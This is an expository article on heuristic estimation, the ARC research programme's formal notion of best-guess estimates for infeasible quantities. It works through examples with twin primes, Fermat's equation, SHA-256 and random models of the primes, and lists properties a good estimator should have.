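# Heuristic estimation: best-guess estimates of quantities that cannot feasibly be computed exactly

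## What a heuristic estimator is

Some quantities have a definite value that nobody can feasibly compute. An example is the number of primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is one billion. That range contains a trillion whole numbers, each about 434 million digits long, so testing them one by one is infeasible. But the count is easy to estimate. By the prime number theorem, about one in every ln x numbers near x is prime. Here that means one in a billion, so a trillion numbers should include about 1,000 primes. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. They are quite confident that the count falls between 500 and 2,000, barring some undiscovered regularity in the primes. Proving those bounds may be impossible without testing the numbers one by one.

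The number of primes in that interval is fixed, and the figure of 1,000 is a best guess only because the reasoner's knowledge is incomplete. A best guess is an estimate based on certain considerations (here just one, the overall density of primes), and it changes when someone points out another consideration that matters. A heuristic argument is reasoning that informs such a guess without guaranteeing it. Mathematicians and physicists use heuristic arguments constantly, but very few people have tried to write down rules for turning an argument into a number. A heuristic estimator is a proposed algorithm that would follow such rules.

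### The definition

The term comes from Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). All three then worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. The notation here is from the 2024 paper.

The estimator, written G for "guesser", takes two inputs. The first is Y, a formal expression for a real number, such as a count, a sum, or the average output of a circuit. Y can also stand for a statement, with the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and then you can read the estimate as a probability. The second input is Π = {π₁, …, πₘ}, a set of arguments about Y in some formal language. The output is a single number, G(Y | Π), the best guess of Y given Π.

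G has to be efficient, meaning that it finishes in a feasible amount of time, because an algorithm with unlimited time could ignore Π and compute Y exactly. G only combines the arguments it receives, and a person or another program has to find them. If G receives only one crude argument, it returns a crude estimate even when it works correctly.

Π is a set because heuristic arguments are defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn an earlier one. If Alice has a reason to think Y is large and Bob has a reason to think it is small, a sensible estimate has to draw on both reasons.

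All this remains a proposal. Algorithms exist for particular kinds of Y, but nobody has produced a general G that behaves reasonably.

### The sum of twenty digits

The 2024 paper illustrates the intended behaviour with Y, a sum of twenty digits. Each digit is the sixth after the decimal point in the square root of a whole number from 101 to 120.

With no information about the roots, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, so G(Y | ∅) should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. (Strictly, even this estimate requires a short argument that there are twenty terms, each estimated at 4.5.) Now let π₁₀₁ be a proof that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, for instance by checking that 101 lies between the squares of 10.049875 and 10.049876. This fixes one term and leaves the other nineteen estimates unchanged, so G(Y | π₁₀₁) = 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. Adding a proof that the sixth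 digit of the next root is 4 changes the estimate to 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90. With proofs for all twenty digits, the estimate equals the exact value, 78.

| Digits proved so far | Their sum | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 5 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 90 |
| 7 | 19 | 77.5 |
| 16 | 72 | 90 |
| 20 | 78 | 78 |

An argument can be useful without determining a digit exactly. A rougher calculation might show only that the sixth digit of √101 is 5, 6, 7 or 8. The estimate for that term then rises from 4.5 to 6.5, and the estimate for the total rises to 92.

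In the middle rows of the table, the estimate is within half a unit of the truth after seven digits, but after sixteen it is back at 90, as far off as it was at the start. Every proof was valid, and the estimate got worse because the eighth to sixteenth digits happened to be high. Christiano and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, expect that with any estimator, however good, a sound argument can push the estimate the wrong way by chance, and that someone who picks arguments to mislead will usually succeed.

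The example is also an easy test, because even an estimator that the same 2022 paper describes as extremely unreasonable reproduces every row of the table. That estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and it returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds available. With nothing proved, the sum of the twenty digits lies between 0 and 180, so the estimate is 90. With the first digit proved, the sum lies between 5 and 176, so the estimate is 90.5.

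The midpoint rule fails on products. Let A and B each be either 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. AB equals 1 only when A and B both do, so a sensible guess for AB is 1/4. But we can prove only that AB lies between 0 and 1, so the midpoint rule returns 1/2. To do better, an estimator needs a default assumption about how two unknowns relate. ARC's researchers favour the presumption of independence, under which the estimator treats the two as unrelated until an argument shows a relation.

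### Three analogies

A proof checker is a program that takes a formal statement and a purported proof, and returns "proved", "disproved" or no verdict. A heuristic estimator similarly takes a mathematical expression Y and arguments π, and returns a number G(Y | π) as its estimate of Y. Neither program writes the arguments itself. A good estimator would include the checker's work as a special case. If π proves that Y lies between two bounds, then G(Y | π) should lie between them too.

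A proof checker gives no verdict until it has a complete proof, and then its verdict is final. A heuristic estimator has to give an estimate from the start, and that estimate can change as it receives new arguments, unless the arguments it already has amount to a proof. Proof checkers are also better understood. A proof checker is correct if it accepts no proof of a false statement and accepts some proof of every statement that follows from the axioms. Estimators don't yet have an exact definition like this, only a list of properties that a good one should have.

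The estimate G(Y | Π) is also similar to a conditional expectation in probability theory. The expectation of a random quantity X, written E[X], is its average over all outcomes, weighted by probability. The conditional expectation E[X | A] is the average over only the outcomes in which the event A occurs. For one roll of a fair die, the expectation is 3.5, and given that the roll is even, it is 4. Similarly, G(Y | Π) is the best guess of an observer who has done only the computations in Π.

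Unlike a die roll, which has six outcomes to average over, the sixth digit of √101 has only one possible value. Ordinary expectations also have arithmetic built in, so E[2·2] is 4 whatever the evidence. A heuristic estimator that returns 2 for the constant 2 need not return 4 for the expression 2·2, because Π may not contain the multiplication. The 2022 paper wrote its estimator as an E with a tilde, but Christiano and colleagues switched to G in 2024 so that readers would not mistake the estimate for an expectation.

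They think the most intuitive comparison is perhaps with a person's subjective expectation. Suppose a machine mints a coin whose chance of heads, p, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and someone then flips it. A person who knows only this much should put the probability of heads at 1/2. A person who knows p should put it at p, and a person who saw the coin land should put it at 0 or 1. These probabilities differ because each person knows something different about the same coin. Probabilities can also express incomplete knowledge of fixed mathematical facts. In a 2026 post about its research, ARC describes a smart gambler with limited computing power who assigns a 50 per cent probability to the trillionth digit of π being even.

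Unlike a real gambler, G has only Π to go on. Real gamblers also use hunches and half-remembered facts, so two sensible gamblers can disagree. G also differs from the ideal reasoner of the textbooks, who knows every logical consequence of what she knows and would therefore already know the sixth digit of √101. G's probabilities need not be calibrated, so the share of true statements among those to which it assigns 70 per cent could be quite different from 70 per cent. Some other methods of assigning probabilities to undecided mathematical statements, such as logical induction, learn from a record of past successes and failures, whereas G is supposed to respond to the content of an argument the first time it receives it.

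### Covariance, error and the price of sampling

Whether two quantities move together is a matter of their covariance. For X and Z it is

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]·E[Z].

Suppose we flip two fair coins and score heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the flips are independent, the product of the scores averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the covariance is zero. If the second coin always lands the same way as the first, the product averages 1/2 and the covariance is 1/4.

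The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. A digit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 has variance 8.25. When quantities have zero covariance, their variances add, so the sum of twenty unrelated digits has variance 165, whose square root is about 13. An estimate of 90 for the sum of the square-root digits should therefore be off by roughly that much, and it was off by 12.

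Mean squared error is the average squared difference between an estimate and the true value. If the method involves random draws, the average can be taken over those draws. A deterministic estimate of one fixed number has only one error, so researchers average over a family of similar problems instead. For example, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one neural network at a time, then average the squared errors over networks with randomly drawn weights.

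Many of the quantities that interest these researchers are themselves averages, such as the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs 1. The usual way to estimate an average is Monte Carlo sampling: draw m cases at random, evaluate each one, and take the mean of the results. The error of that mean is the average of m separate errors. Squaring it produces m squared terms and a large number of cross terms, one for each pair of different draws. The draws are independent, so the cross terms average out to zero. What is left is m times the variance, divided by m²:

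mean squared error = variance / m.

If the variance is about 1, reaching a mean squared error of ε² takes 1/ε² samples, the baseline that Wu and colleagues set out to beat. The typical error is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of samples, so one more decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many samples. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a simple argument leads to the estimate that a circuit outputs 1 half the time, when the real figure is 49 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 draws to detect the difference.

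### Four ways to get an answer

SHA-256 is a widely used procedure that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. Is there a 256-bit input that makes all the output bits zero? Computing the answer exactly would mean running the procedure on all 2^256 inputs, which no computer could finish. A proof would have to exhibit such an input, find a structural reason for one to exist, or rule out every input. Sampling doesn't help, because a trillion random inputs will almost certainly all miss whether or not such an input exists.

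A heuristic argument gives a usable answer, though without any guarantee. Christiano and colleagues treat the inputs of each operation inside SHA-256 as unrelated, and find that practically every intermediate value, and so every output bit, is as likely to be 0 as 1. If the output bits are also unrelated, each input has a 1 in 2^256 chance of giving all zeros. With 2^256 inputs, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 2^−256)^(2^256), or about 63 per cent.

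| Method | What it needs | What it costs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact computation | The definition of Y | Often more steps than any computer can perform | The true value |
| Proof of bounds | Reasoning that excludes every other possibility | A search for a proof, which may never succeed | That Y lies within the bounds |
| Monte Carlo sampling | A Y that is an average, and a way to draw random cases | One evaluation per sample | A mean squared error of variance / m, whatever the structure of the problem |
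| Heuristic estimation | Arguments about the structure of Y | Finding the arguments, then running the estimator | Nothing in general |

A proof is much harder to find than an estimate because it has to rule out every correlation that could make the conclusion false, including those nobody has thought of, while an estimate only has to account for the correlations somebody has noticed. Partly for this reason, ARC thinks it is infeasible to prove tight bounds on the interesting behaviour of large neural networks, and hopes that heuristic arguments can be much shorter than proofs.

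A heuristic estimator may evaluate some cases, as sampling does, but it uses them differently. ARC illustrates this with the Liouville function, which is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors and −1 for a number with an odd number. The task is to estimate its average over all the numbers up to 2^30. Suppose someone evaluates 1,000 of them and the values add up to 32, an ordinary excess for 1,000 coin flips. Sampling divides 32 by 1,000 and gives an estimate of 0.032. A heuristic estimator that presumes the two signs are equally common, and the values at different numbers unrelated, gets no information from those 1,000 values about the rest. It therefore estimates that the rest add up to zero, and divides 32 by 2^30 to get roughly 0.00000003. If the presumption is right, the true average is probably around 0.00003 in size, and the heuristic estimate is about a thousand times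 closer to it than the sampling estimate.

Sampling can also do better than a heuristic estimator. Suppose a crude argument suggests that a function of n bits averages 0, but a hundred random inputs all give 1. Sampling estimates the average as 1. A heuristic estimator given only the crude argument and these values returns 100/2^n, because nothing in Π connects the checked inputs with the rest. If the function does output 1 everywhere, the sampling estimate is correct, while the heuristic estimate stays far too low until someone supplies an argument that explains the constant output.

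Heuristic estimation is worthwhile when good arguments are available and sampling takes a lot of computation. Rare events are the clearest case. Suppose an event requires three conditions at once, each with a one-in-a-million chance, and an argument shows that the conditions are independent. ARC estimates that finding the event's probability by sampling it directly would take around 10^18 draws, while estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying would take around three million.

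### Where the idea came from

The reasoning is much older than the name. Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set in 1936, and Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam treated Fermat's last theorem in a similar way in 1971. The 2022 paper takes its central rule from a 2012 blog post by the mathematician Terence Tao. Tao advised treating mathematical events as independent unless there is an obvious reason for them to be correlated, and, where there is one, allowing for that correlation and presuming independence otherwise. Christiano and colleagues kept this rule and asked whether an algorithm could apply it across many fields without also accepting spurious arguments. They left the question open. The 2024 paper added the requirement that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors, but the researchers did not find a formal version that satisfied them.

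During 2024 ARC turned towards modelling the values that occur inside a network or circuit, and in 2025 it adopted the more concrete goal of matching or beating sampling at estimating average outputs. ARC describes the newer work as a descendant of heuristic estimation, but the new algorithms are narrower than G. Wu and colleagues published one in May 2026 for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks that alternate multiplication by a matrix of weights with a simple nonlinear function. It takes the weights and an error tolerance as input but, unlike G, no set of arguments. For random networks that are wide enough, it reaches a given mean squared error with substantially less arithmetic than sampling.

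## The default guess that unrelated things are independent

Under the presumption of independence, someone who knows the chance of A and the chance of B, but nothing about how the two are related, estimates the chance that both happen by multiplying:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

For averages, the same rule is to estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Christiano and colleagues consider this almost inevitable for anyone who has to guess, because someone who doesn't know how X and Y are related has no reason to expect a positive correlation rather than a negative one.

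Tao's 2012 post calls this the "basic heuristic", for events that have no obvious reason to be strongly correlated. If there is an obvious correlation and we don't suspect any others, his "advanced heuristic" is to treat the events as conditionally independent given whatever causes the correlation. For example, umbrella carrying is correlated between two strangers in the same city because both tend to carry umbrellas when it rains. But among rainy days alone, or dry days alone, knowing whether one stranger has an umbrella may not help us predict whether the other does. To apply the advanced heuristic, we split the problem into cases according to the common cause, multiply within each case, and add up the results.

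Neither heuristic defines what counts as an "obvious" reason, so the mathematician has to judge. The right default is much less clear when there are three or more quantities and only partial knowledge of how they relate.

### Counting twin primes

A twin prime pair is a pair of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to estimate how many such pairs there are up to some large number N. By the prime number theorem, a random number x up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, and so does x + 2. The chance that both are prime is very hard to work out, so we presume the two events are independent and multiply their chances, which gives 1/ln²N. There are N numbers to try, so we expect about N/ln²N pairs. For N = one million, ln N is about 13.8, so roughly one number in 191 should start a pair, which gives about 5,239 pairs.

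The actual number is 8,169, so this first estimate is more than a third too low. Part of the shortfall comes from correlations we ignored.

The largest involves the prime 2. If x is odd, then x + 2 is odd too, and an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as a number picked at random. Following the advanced heuristic, we split the numbers into odd and even. For odd x, x and x + 2 each have a 2/ln N chance of being prime, and multiplying these gives a 4/ln²N chance that both are. Only half of all numbers are odd, and the even ones contribute nothing, so the overall chance is 2/ln²N, double the first estimate.

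The prime 3 pulls the other way. If x leaves remainder 0 when divided by 3, then x is a multiple of 3, and if it leaves remainder 1, then x + 2 is. So (apart from the pair 3 and 5) a twin prime pair can only start at an x with remainder 2, which is one number in three. Numbers that are not multiples of 3 are 1.5 times as likely to be prime as numbers in general, so the correction is 1/3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3/4. For any prime p above 2, the same reasoning gives

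(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²,

which is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7, and gets closer to 1 as p grows. Multiplying all these factors together, including the 2 from the even numbers, gives about 1.32. Number theorists write this as 2C₂, where C₂ ≈ 0.660 is the twin prime constant. The estimate for one million rises to 6,917.

It is still 15 per cent too low, this time because of a shortcut. We gave every number the chance of being prime that holds near N, but smaller numbers are more often prime. Near 1,000, the uncorrected chance of a twin pair is about 1 in 48, compared with 1 in 191 near one million. To fix this, we use the right density at each point and add up, which turns the formula into an integral:

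2C₂ ∫₂ᴺ dt / (ln t)².

G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood conjectured in 1923 that this estimate is right in the long run and that no further correlations matter. The last two columns of the table come from the Prime Pages' reference page *Twin Primes*, and the two before them come from the simple formulas.

| N | N/ln²N | 2C₂N/ln²N | Integral | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 5,239 | 6,917 | 8,248 | 8,169 |
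| 10⁸ | 294,706 | 389,107 | 440,368 | 440,312 |
| 10¹⁰ | 18,861,170 | 24,902,848 | 27,411,417 | 27,412,679 |

At one million, the integral is 79 pairs too high. If the pairs were independent random events, their number would typically differ from its average by about the square root of that average, which here is about 91. Chance is therefore enough to explain the gap, without another correlation. The error also changes sign, with the integral slightly too high at 10⁸ and slightly too low at 10¹⁰. Brent's *Irregularities in the Distribution of Primes and Twin Primes* tabulates the extremes of these fluctuations up to 8 × 10¹⁰.

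The simple formula with the constant approaches the true count slowly. It is still about 5 per cent too low at 10¹⁸, the highest limit in OEIS's *Number of twin prime pairs below 10^n*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The integral is far more accurate. In *Twin Prime Statistics*, Dubner (2005) describes the integral's results as excellent up to about 10¹⁶ and presents statistics that support it up to 10⁶⁰⁰.

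The expected number of twin prime pairs grows without limit as N grows, so if we also treat different pairs as independent, infinitely many should occur with probability 1. This is not a proof, but MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, says that the twin prime conjecture "seems almost certain to be true". Yitang Zhang showed in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and other mathematicians had lowered that bound to 246 by 2014. In September 2026 Weijie Su, a statistician who works at OpenAI, announced a bound of 186, reached with the help of an AI model. He told the Chinese journalist 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that a proof of the twin prime conjecture was still very far away, because the method runs into a structural obstacle before the bound gets down to 2.

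### Bad luck and overlooked connections

An estimate of this kind can be wrong for two quite different reasons, which Christiano and colleagues call chance and defeasibility.

An estimate can be wrong through ordinary luck. For example, each number between 10,000 and 10,100 has roughly a 1 in 100 chance of starting a twin prime pair. We should therefore expect about one pair, but finding none or several wouldn't be very surprising. The interval contains four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. With the factor of 1.32 included, the expected number is nearer 1.6, and four or more should turn up about 7 per cent of the time. So this was fairly unusual luck, but not a reason to doubt the method.

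Defeasibility means that someone may notice a connection that changes the answer completely. Suppose we ask about x and x + 1 instead of x and x + 2. Each is prime with a chance of about 1/ln N, so the same argument predicts about N/ln²N pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3, even though the argument gives infinitely many pairs with probability 1.

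The correction factor for the prime 2 is now zero instead of 2, because x and x + 1 are never both odd. The first calculation gave no sign of this problem. The probabilities in such arguments measure only the uncertainty from chance, so "probability 1" means "certain, if the presumptions hold". The arguments don't estimate how likely the presumptions are to hold. The connection between x and x + 1 is obvious, but in over a century of looking for connections between x and x + 2, mathematicians have found only corrections that change the count by a moderate factor. This is good evidence, though not a guarantee, that the presumptions hold for x and x + 2.

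Jenner (2022) explains in *ARC paper*, an outside summary of the 2022 work, that finding such a correlation should lead to a more sophisticated heuristic argument, which may have a different conclusion. Fermat's equation is a good example because the heuristic argument about it goes through several revisions and we know the right answer.

### Fermat's equation

Fermat's last theorem is the statement that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s. Without a proof, what would the presumption of independence have suggested about whether the theorem is true?

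If the exponent n and the larger number a are fixed and b is a whole number from 1 to a, then aⁿ + bⁿ is greater than aⁿ and at most 2aⁿ. That range contains aⁿ whole numbers. For n = 4 and a = 6, it runs from 1,297 to 2,592 and contains 1,296 numbers. Six of them have the form 6⁴ + b⁴, and only one, 7⁴ = 2,401, is a fourth power. If these two properties are unrelated, the chance that a random number in the range has both is 6/1,296 × 1/1,296, or about 1 in 280,000. If we also treat the 1,296 numbers as independent of each other, the chance that at least one has both properties is about 0.5 per cent.

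The true proportion of numbers with both properties can't be 1 in 280,000. The range has only 1,296 numbers, so the proportion is either zero or at least 1 in 1,296. The estimate doesn't have to be a value the true proportion could take, because it combines uncertainty about which number we pick with uncertainty about where the fourth powers fall.

For general n and a, the same steps give a chance of about

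⌊(2^(1/n) − 1)a⌋ / aⁿ⁻¹,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. To get the chance of a solution for any a at all, Christiano and colleagues presume independence once more, between different values of a. They get the following estimates.

| Exponent n | Estimated chance that a solution exists |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.14% |
| 6 and above, together | 0.005% |

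The estimates differ so much between exponents because the expected number of solutions for each a shrinks roughly like 1/aⁿ⁻². With n = 2 it doesn't shrink at all, so solutions should be plentiful, and they are (3² + 4² = 5² is the first). With n = 3 it shrinks like 1/a, and the sum of 1/a over all whole numbers grows without limit, though extremely slowly. With n = 4 it shrinks like 1/a², whose sum is finite and comes mostly from small values of a.

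The 2.8 per cent for exponent 4 is only a first estimate. Christiano and colleagues revise it four times.

They first check the smallest case, a = 6, where the only candidate is 7⁴ − 6⁴ = 1,105. This lies between 5⁴ = 625 and 6⁴ = 1,296, so it is not a fourth power. Ruling it out lowers the estimate by about half a percentage point, to 2.3 per cent. The candidate's failure needs no deep explanation, because its estimated probability was already 99.5 per cent.

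Next, solutions for different values of a are connected. If a, b and c solve the equation, so do 2a, 2b and 2c, and any other multiples. Conversely, any solution in which a and b share a factor is a multiple of a smaller solution. So if no smaller solution exists, only values of a and b with no common factor need to be considered. About 61 per cent of pairs of whole numbers (6/π²) have no common factor, which lowers the estimate to 1.4 per cent.

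The third revision instead raises the estimate by about 18 per cent of its value, to 1.7 per cent. Numbers of the form a⁴ + b⁴ are much more common near the bottom of the range than near the top, and fourth powers are also slightly more common there, which makes the two sets more likely to overlap.

The last one concerns remainders on division by 5. Every fourth power leaves remainder 0 or 1. When a is a multiple of 5 and shares no factor with b, both a⁴ + b⁴ and c⁴ must leave remainder 1, which makes a match four times as likely as for random numbers that are not multiples of 5. When a is not a multiple of 5, a match becomes slightly less likely than before. Overall, the estimate rises by a third, to 2.2 per cent. Other divisors require similar adjustments, some of which raise the estimate and some of which lower it.

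The estimate went from 2.8 to 2.3, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.2 per cent. All four revisions were legitimate, and they left the estimate not far from where it began. Checking small cases is much more effective, because they account for nearly all the remaining probability of a solution. After a modest number of checks, Christiano and colleagues put the probability that no exponent above 3 has a solution at 99.99 per cent. This agrees with the theorem, but like every figure here it accounts only for solutions that would arise by chance.

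### One identity that changes the answer

For exponent 3 the first estimate says that a solution almost surely exists, and it is wrong.

Only about one solution was expected with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to one million. A search up to one million finds none. With three expected, the chance of this was about 1/e³, or 5 per cent. That is a reason for suspicion, but it is far from the kind of outrageous coincidence that, according to Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, always has a reason.

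Here there was one. If a³ + b³ = c³, then it is also true that

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³.

The three expressions in the outer brackets are whole numbers, so any solution produces another with far larger numbers, which produces a third, and so on. This is different from doubling or tripling a, b and c, and it makes solutions of very different sizes depend on each other. Christiano and colleagues write that a more careful analysis can show that every large solution comes from smaller ones in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability goes from 1 to 0.

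The first estimate treated each value of a as an independent chance of success. Each chance was tiny, but there were infinitely many of them, so one seemed bound to succeed. In fact, the large cases all depend on the small ones, so there are only a few independent chances, and they have all failed. Many cubic equations either have infinitely many solutions, because a few small ones keep generating others, or have hardly any.

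Mathematicians found the identity centuries before anyone proved Fermat's last theorem, so overturning a heuristic argument can be much easier than settling the general question by proof. But the identity is harder to notice than a pattern in odd and even numbers. Someone who did the first calculation carefully and then made every correction that worked for exponent 4 would still have been confident of the wrong answer.

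Christiano and colleagues think that this failure is peculiar to the cubic equation, and that a prediction of a few rare solutions is usually right. Their example is a conjecture that Leonhard Euler made in 1769, that no positive whole numbers satisfy

a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴.

The basic heuristic suggests that Euler was wrong. There are about D³ ways to choose a, b and c up to some size D, and a number as large as D⁴ has a chance of very roughly 1/D³ of being a fourth power. The product of these doesn't depend on D, so we should expect about the same small number of new solutions each time D doubles. This means there should be infinitely many solutions, though they should be extremely sparse.

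Nobody found one for more than two centuries. Then in 1988 Noam Elkies disproved Euler's conjecture, and Roger Frye found the smallest counterexample:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Every case up to 400,000 supported Euler's conjecture, so anyone judging by small cases alone would have believed it. The heuristic argument explained how the conjecture could hold in all those cases and still be false. But nearly the same argument failed for cubes. In both, the expected number of solutions grows without limit but very slowly, and nothing in the first calculation shows which of the two predictions to trust. Two examples, chosen because they are instructive, also can't show how often such predictions are correct.

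### Outside number theory

The presumption of independence applies to more than primes and powers. The earlier estimate for SHA-256, a chance of 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) that some input gives all zeros, depends entirely on it.

The presumption is slightly false for SHA-256, which is a fixed procedure with no randomness in it. Christiano and colleagues say that arguments that change the estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶ are easy to find. But an argument that changed it by 2⁻¹²⁸, still a tiny amount, would be a major development in codebreaking. Nobody can check this estimate by counting zeros, the way one can count twin primes, so the case for it rests on the absence of any known structure that would change it.

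They also give an example from physics. Fifteen perfectly elastic balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. The problem is to estimate the chance that most of them are on the left after twenty seconds. Computing this exactly would require tracking the joint distribution of all 15 balls through every collision, which is intractable. The calculation is easy if we treat the positions and velocities of different balls as independent. After twenty seconds, each ball is almost equally likely to be on either side. There can't be a tie with an odd number of balls, so the chance is about 50 per cent.

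They point out that in each of these examples, the presumption of independence is the only uncertain step, and everything else is ordinary deduction. This kind of reasoning therefore differs from other informal evidence in mathematics, such as checking many special cases, or doubting a theorem because it contains the constant 3.14158, which looks like it should be π.

### Random models of the primes

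Number theorists already make some of this precise by replacing the primes with a random set. In Cramér's model, each whole number x above 1 goes into the set with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. A statement that is true of such a set with high probability is probably true of the primes. For Fermat's last theorem, Erdős and Ulam replaced the perfect nth powers with a random set of about the same density and proved that the corresponding statement almost surely holds.

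These models give definite answers because one can prove statements about a random set. But Christiano and colleagues are dissatisfied with them because each covers a narrow range of questions. Cramér's model, for example, doesn't apply to pool balls or SHA-256. Christiano and colleagues would prefer to derive the models from something simpler than to accept a long list of them as axioms.

They sketch how this might go for the 1/ln x in Cramér's model. A number x is prime if no smaller prime divides it. A prime p divides a random number with chance 1/p, so if we treat divisibility by different primes as independent, the chance that x is prime is the product of (1 − 1/p) over all primes p below x. This product depends on how common the smaller primes are, which depends on the same formula. If P is the density of primes near x, then P falls at a rate of about P²/x as x increases, which gives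 P ≈ 1/ln x.

That is the right answer, but a more direct version of the argument gives the wrong one. Putting the actual primes below one million into the product gives about 4 per cent, while the true density of primes near one million is about 7 per cent. (Franz Mertens worked out the size of this product in 1874.) The presumption of independence is inaccurate here, since a number below one million can't have two different prime factors above 1,000. The self-consistent version happens to give the right density, but an algorithm would need some way to choose between the two versions.

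Applying a random model takes judgement too. About half of the members of Cramér's random set are even, so it contains infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers, whereas 2 and 3 are the only consecutive primes. Mathematicians avoid this problem by using the model only for what they informally call "global" questions. A person who understands the primes can usually tell which questions are global, but a program needs a rule for identifying them.

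Even for suitable questions the model needs corrections, such as the missing factor of 1.32 for twin primes. The natural remedy is to let people prove facts about the primes, and then consider only random sets that share those facts. Christiano and colleagues note in passing that this would let anyone reach any conclusion. Suppose someone wants to argue that there are no twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, where in fact there are four pairs. She proves that the primes have the property "either the set has no twin pair between 10,000 and 10,100, or it matches the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on exactly up to 1,000". The second half is true of the primes, so the whole statement is true. But a random set almost never matches that list, so nearly all random sets with the property have it because of the first half. Under the model, the interval then almost certainly contains no twin primes. Her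 proof is valid, so the false conclusion comes entirely from her choice of what to prove.

### How many open problems have such an argument?

To gauge roughly how widely the presumption of independence applies, Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory. They estimate that they could find a probabilistic argument they consider convincing for more than 75 per cent of the conjectures. Cramér's model would justify about 30 per cent, and the kind of argument used above for Fermat's equation about 6 per cent, so many of the others need an argument tailored to the conjecture. Most of the conjectures without a convincing argument were either not elementary or hard to judge without expertise in number theory, and they believe an expert could find convincing arguments for more than 90 per cent of the total.

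They add that these figures should not be taken too seriously. The same people looked for the arguments and decided whether they were convincing, and without a formal definition of a heuristic argument they had no way to limit their own bias. They also couldn't measure how often an equally convincing argument could be made for a false conclusion. That seems the more serious limitation. Since all of the problems are unsolved, the survey shows how often a plausible argument is available, but not how often such arguments are right.

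Mathematicians still rely on such judgements. Gowers (2023) argues that they are essential to research, because anyone looking for a proof has to keep deciding whether an approach is worth continuing. Experts can usually tell which correlations matter and which "facts" someone has picked to mislead. To have an algorithm make these judgements, one has to define good behaviour without relying on an expert's sense of what is obvious.

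## Properties an estimator should have

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues proposed six properties that any adequate estimator should have. They don't claim the list is complete, and an estimator with all six could still be unreasonable.

### The six properties

The first two make G behave like an expectation. For any constant c,

G(c | Π) = c,

so no argument can change the estimate of 7 from 7. The second is linearity. For any quantities X and Y and any constants a and b,

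G(aX + bY | Π) = a·G(X | Π) + b·G(Y | Π).

True averages add up in this way whether or not X and Y are related, so linearity doesn't depend on the presumption of independence. The estimate of 20 × 4.5 = 90 for the sum of twenty digits used linearity. Without it, the estimated number of twin primes up to one million could differ from the sum of the estimates for the two halves of that range.

The third property is respect for proofs. If someone has a proof that X ≥ 0, there should be a corresponding argument π* such that

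G(X | π*, π₁, …, πₘ) ≥ 0

whatever the other arguments are. Here π* is the proof rewritten in the estimator's formal language. The property mentions only the bound 0, but the first two properties extend it to other bounds. A proof that X ≥ 5 is also a proof that X − 5 ≥ 0, so it forces the estimate of X to be at least 5. A proof that X = Y amounts to two proofs, one that X − Y ≥ 0 and one that Y − X ≥ 0, and together they force the two estimates to be equal.

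Fourth, an irrelevant argument should make no difference. If π* has no bearing on X, then

G(X | π*, π₁, …, πₘ) = G(X | π₁, …, πₘ).

For instance, a proof of the sixth digit of √102 should not change the estimate of the sixth digit of √101.

Fifth, repeating or reordering the arguments should make no difference either. If two lists contain the same arguments, so that {π₁, …, πₘ} = {π′₁, …, π′ₖ}, then

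G(X | π₁, …, πₘ) = G(X | π′₁, …, π′ₖ).

This excludes some simple ways of combining arguments, such as averaging. Suppose Alice's argument gives an estimate of 10 and Bob's gives 20. An estimator that averages everything it receives returns 15, but it returns 12.5 if Alice submits her argument three times.

The sixth property is the presumption of independence. If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, then

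G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π).

An estimator should not always estimate a product by multiplying the estimates of its factors. Suppose A is an unknown bit, 0 or 1, with an estimate of 1/2. Multiplying would give 1/4 for A × A, but A × A equals A, so the estimate has to be 1/2 once someone points this out. Christiano and colleagues also describe a very bad estimator that uses only the form of a statement and presumes independence everywhere. It treats "every whole number has this property" as an enormous list of separate claims and multiplies their probabilities, so it gives almost every such statement probability 0.

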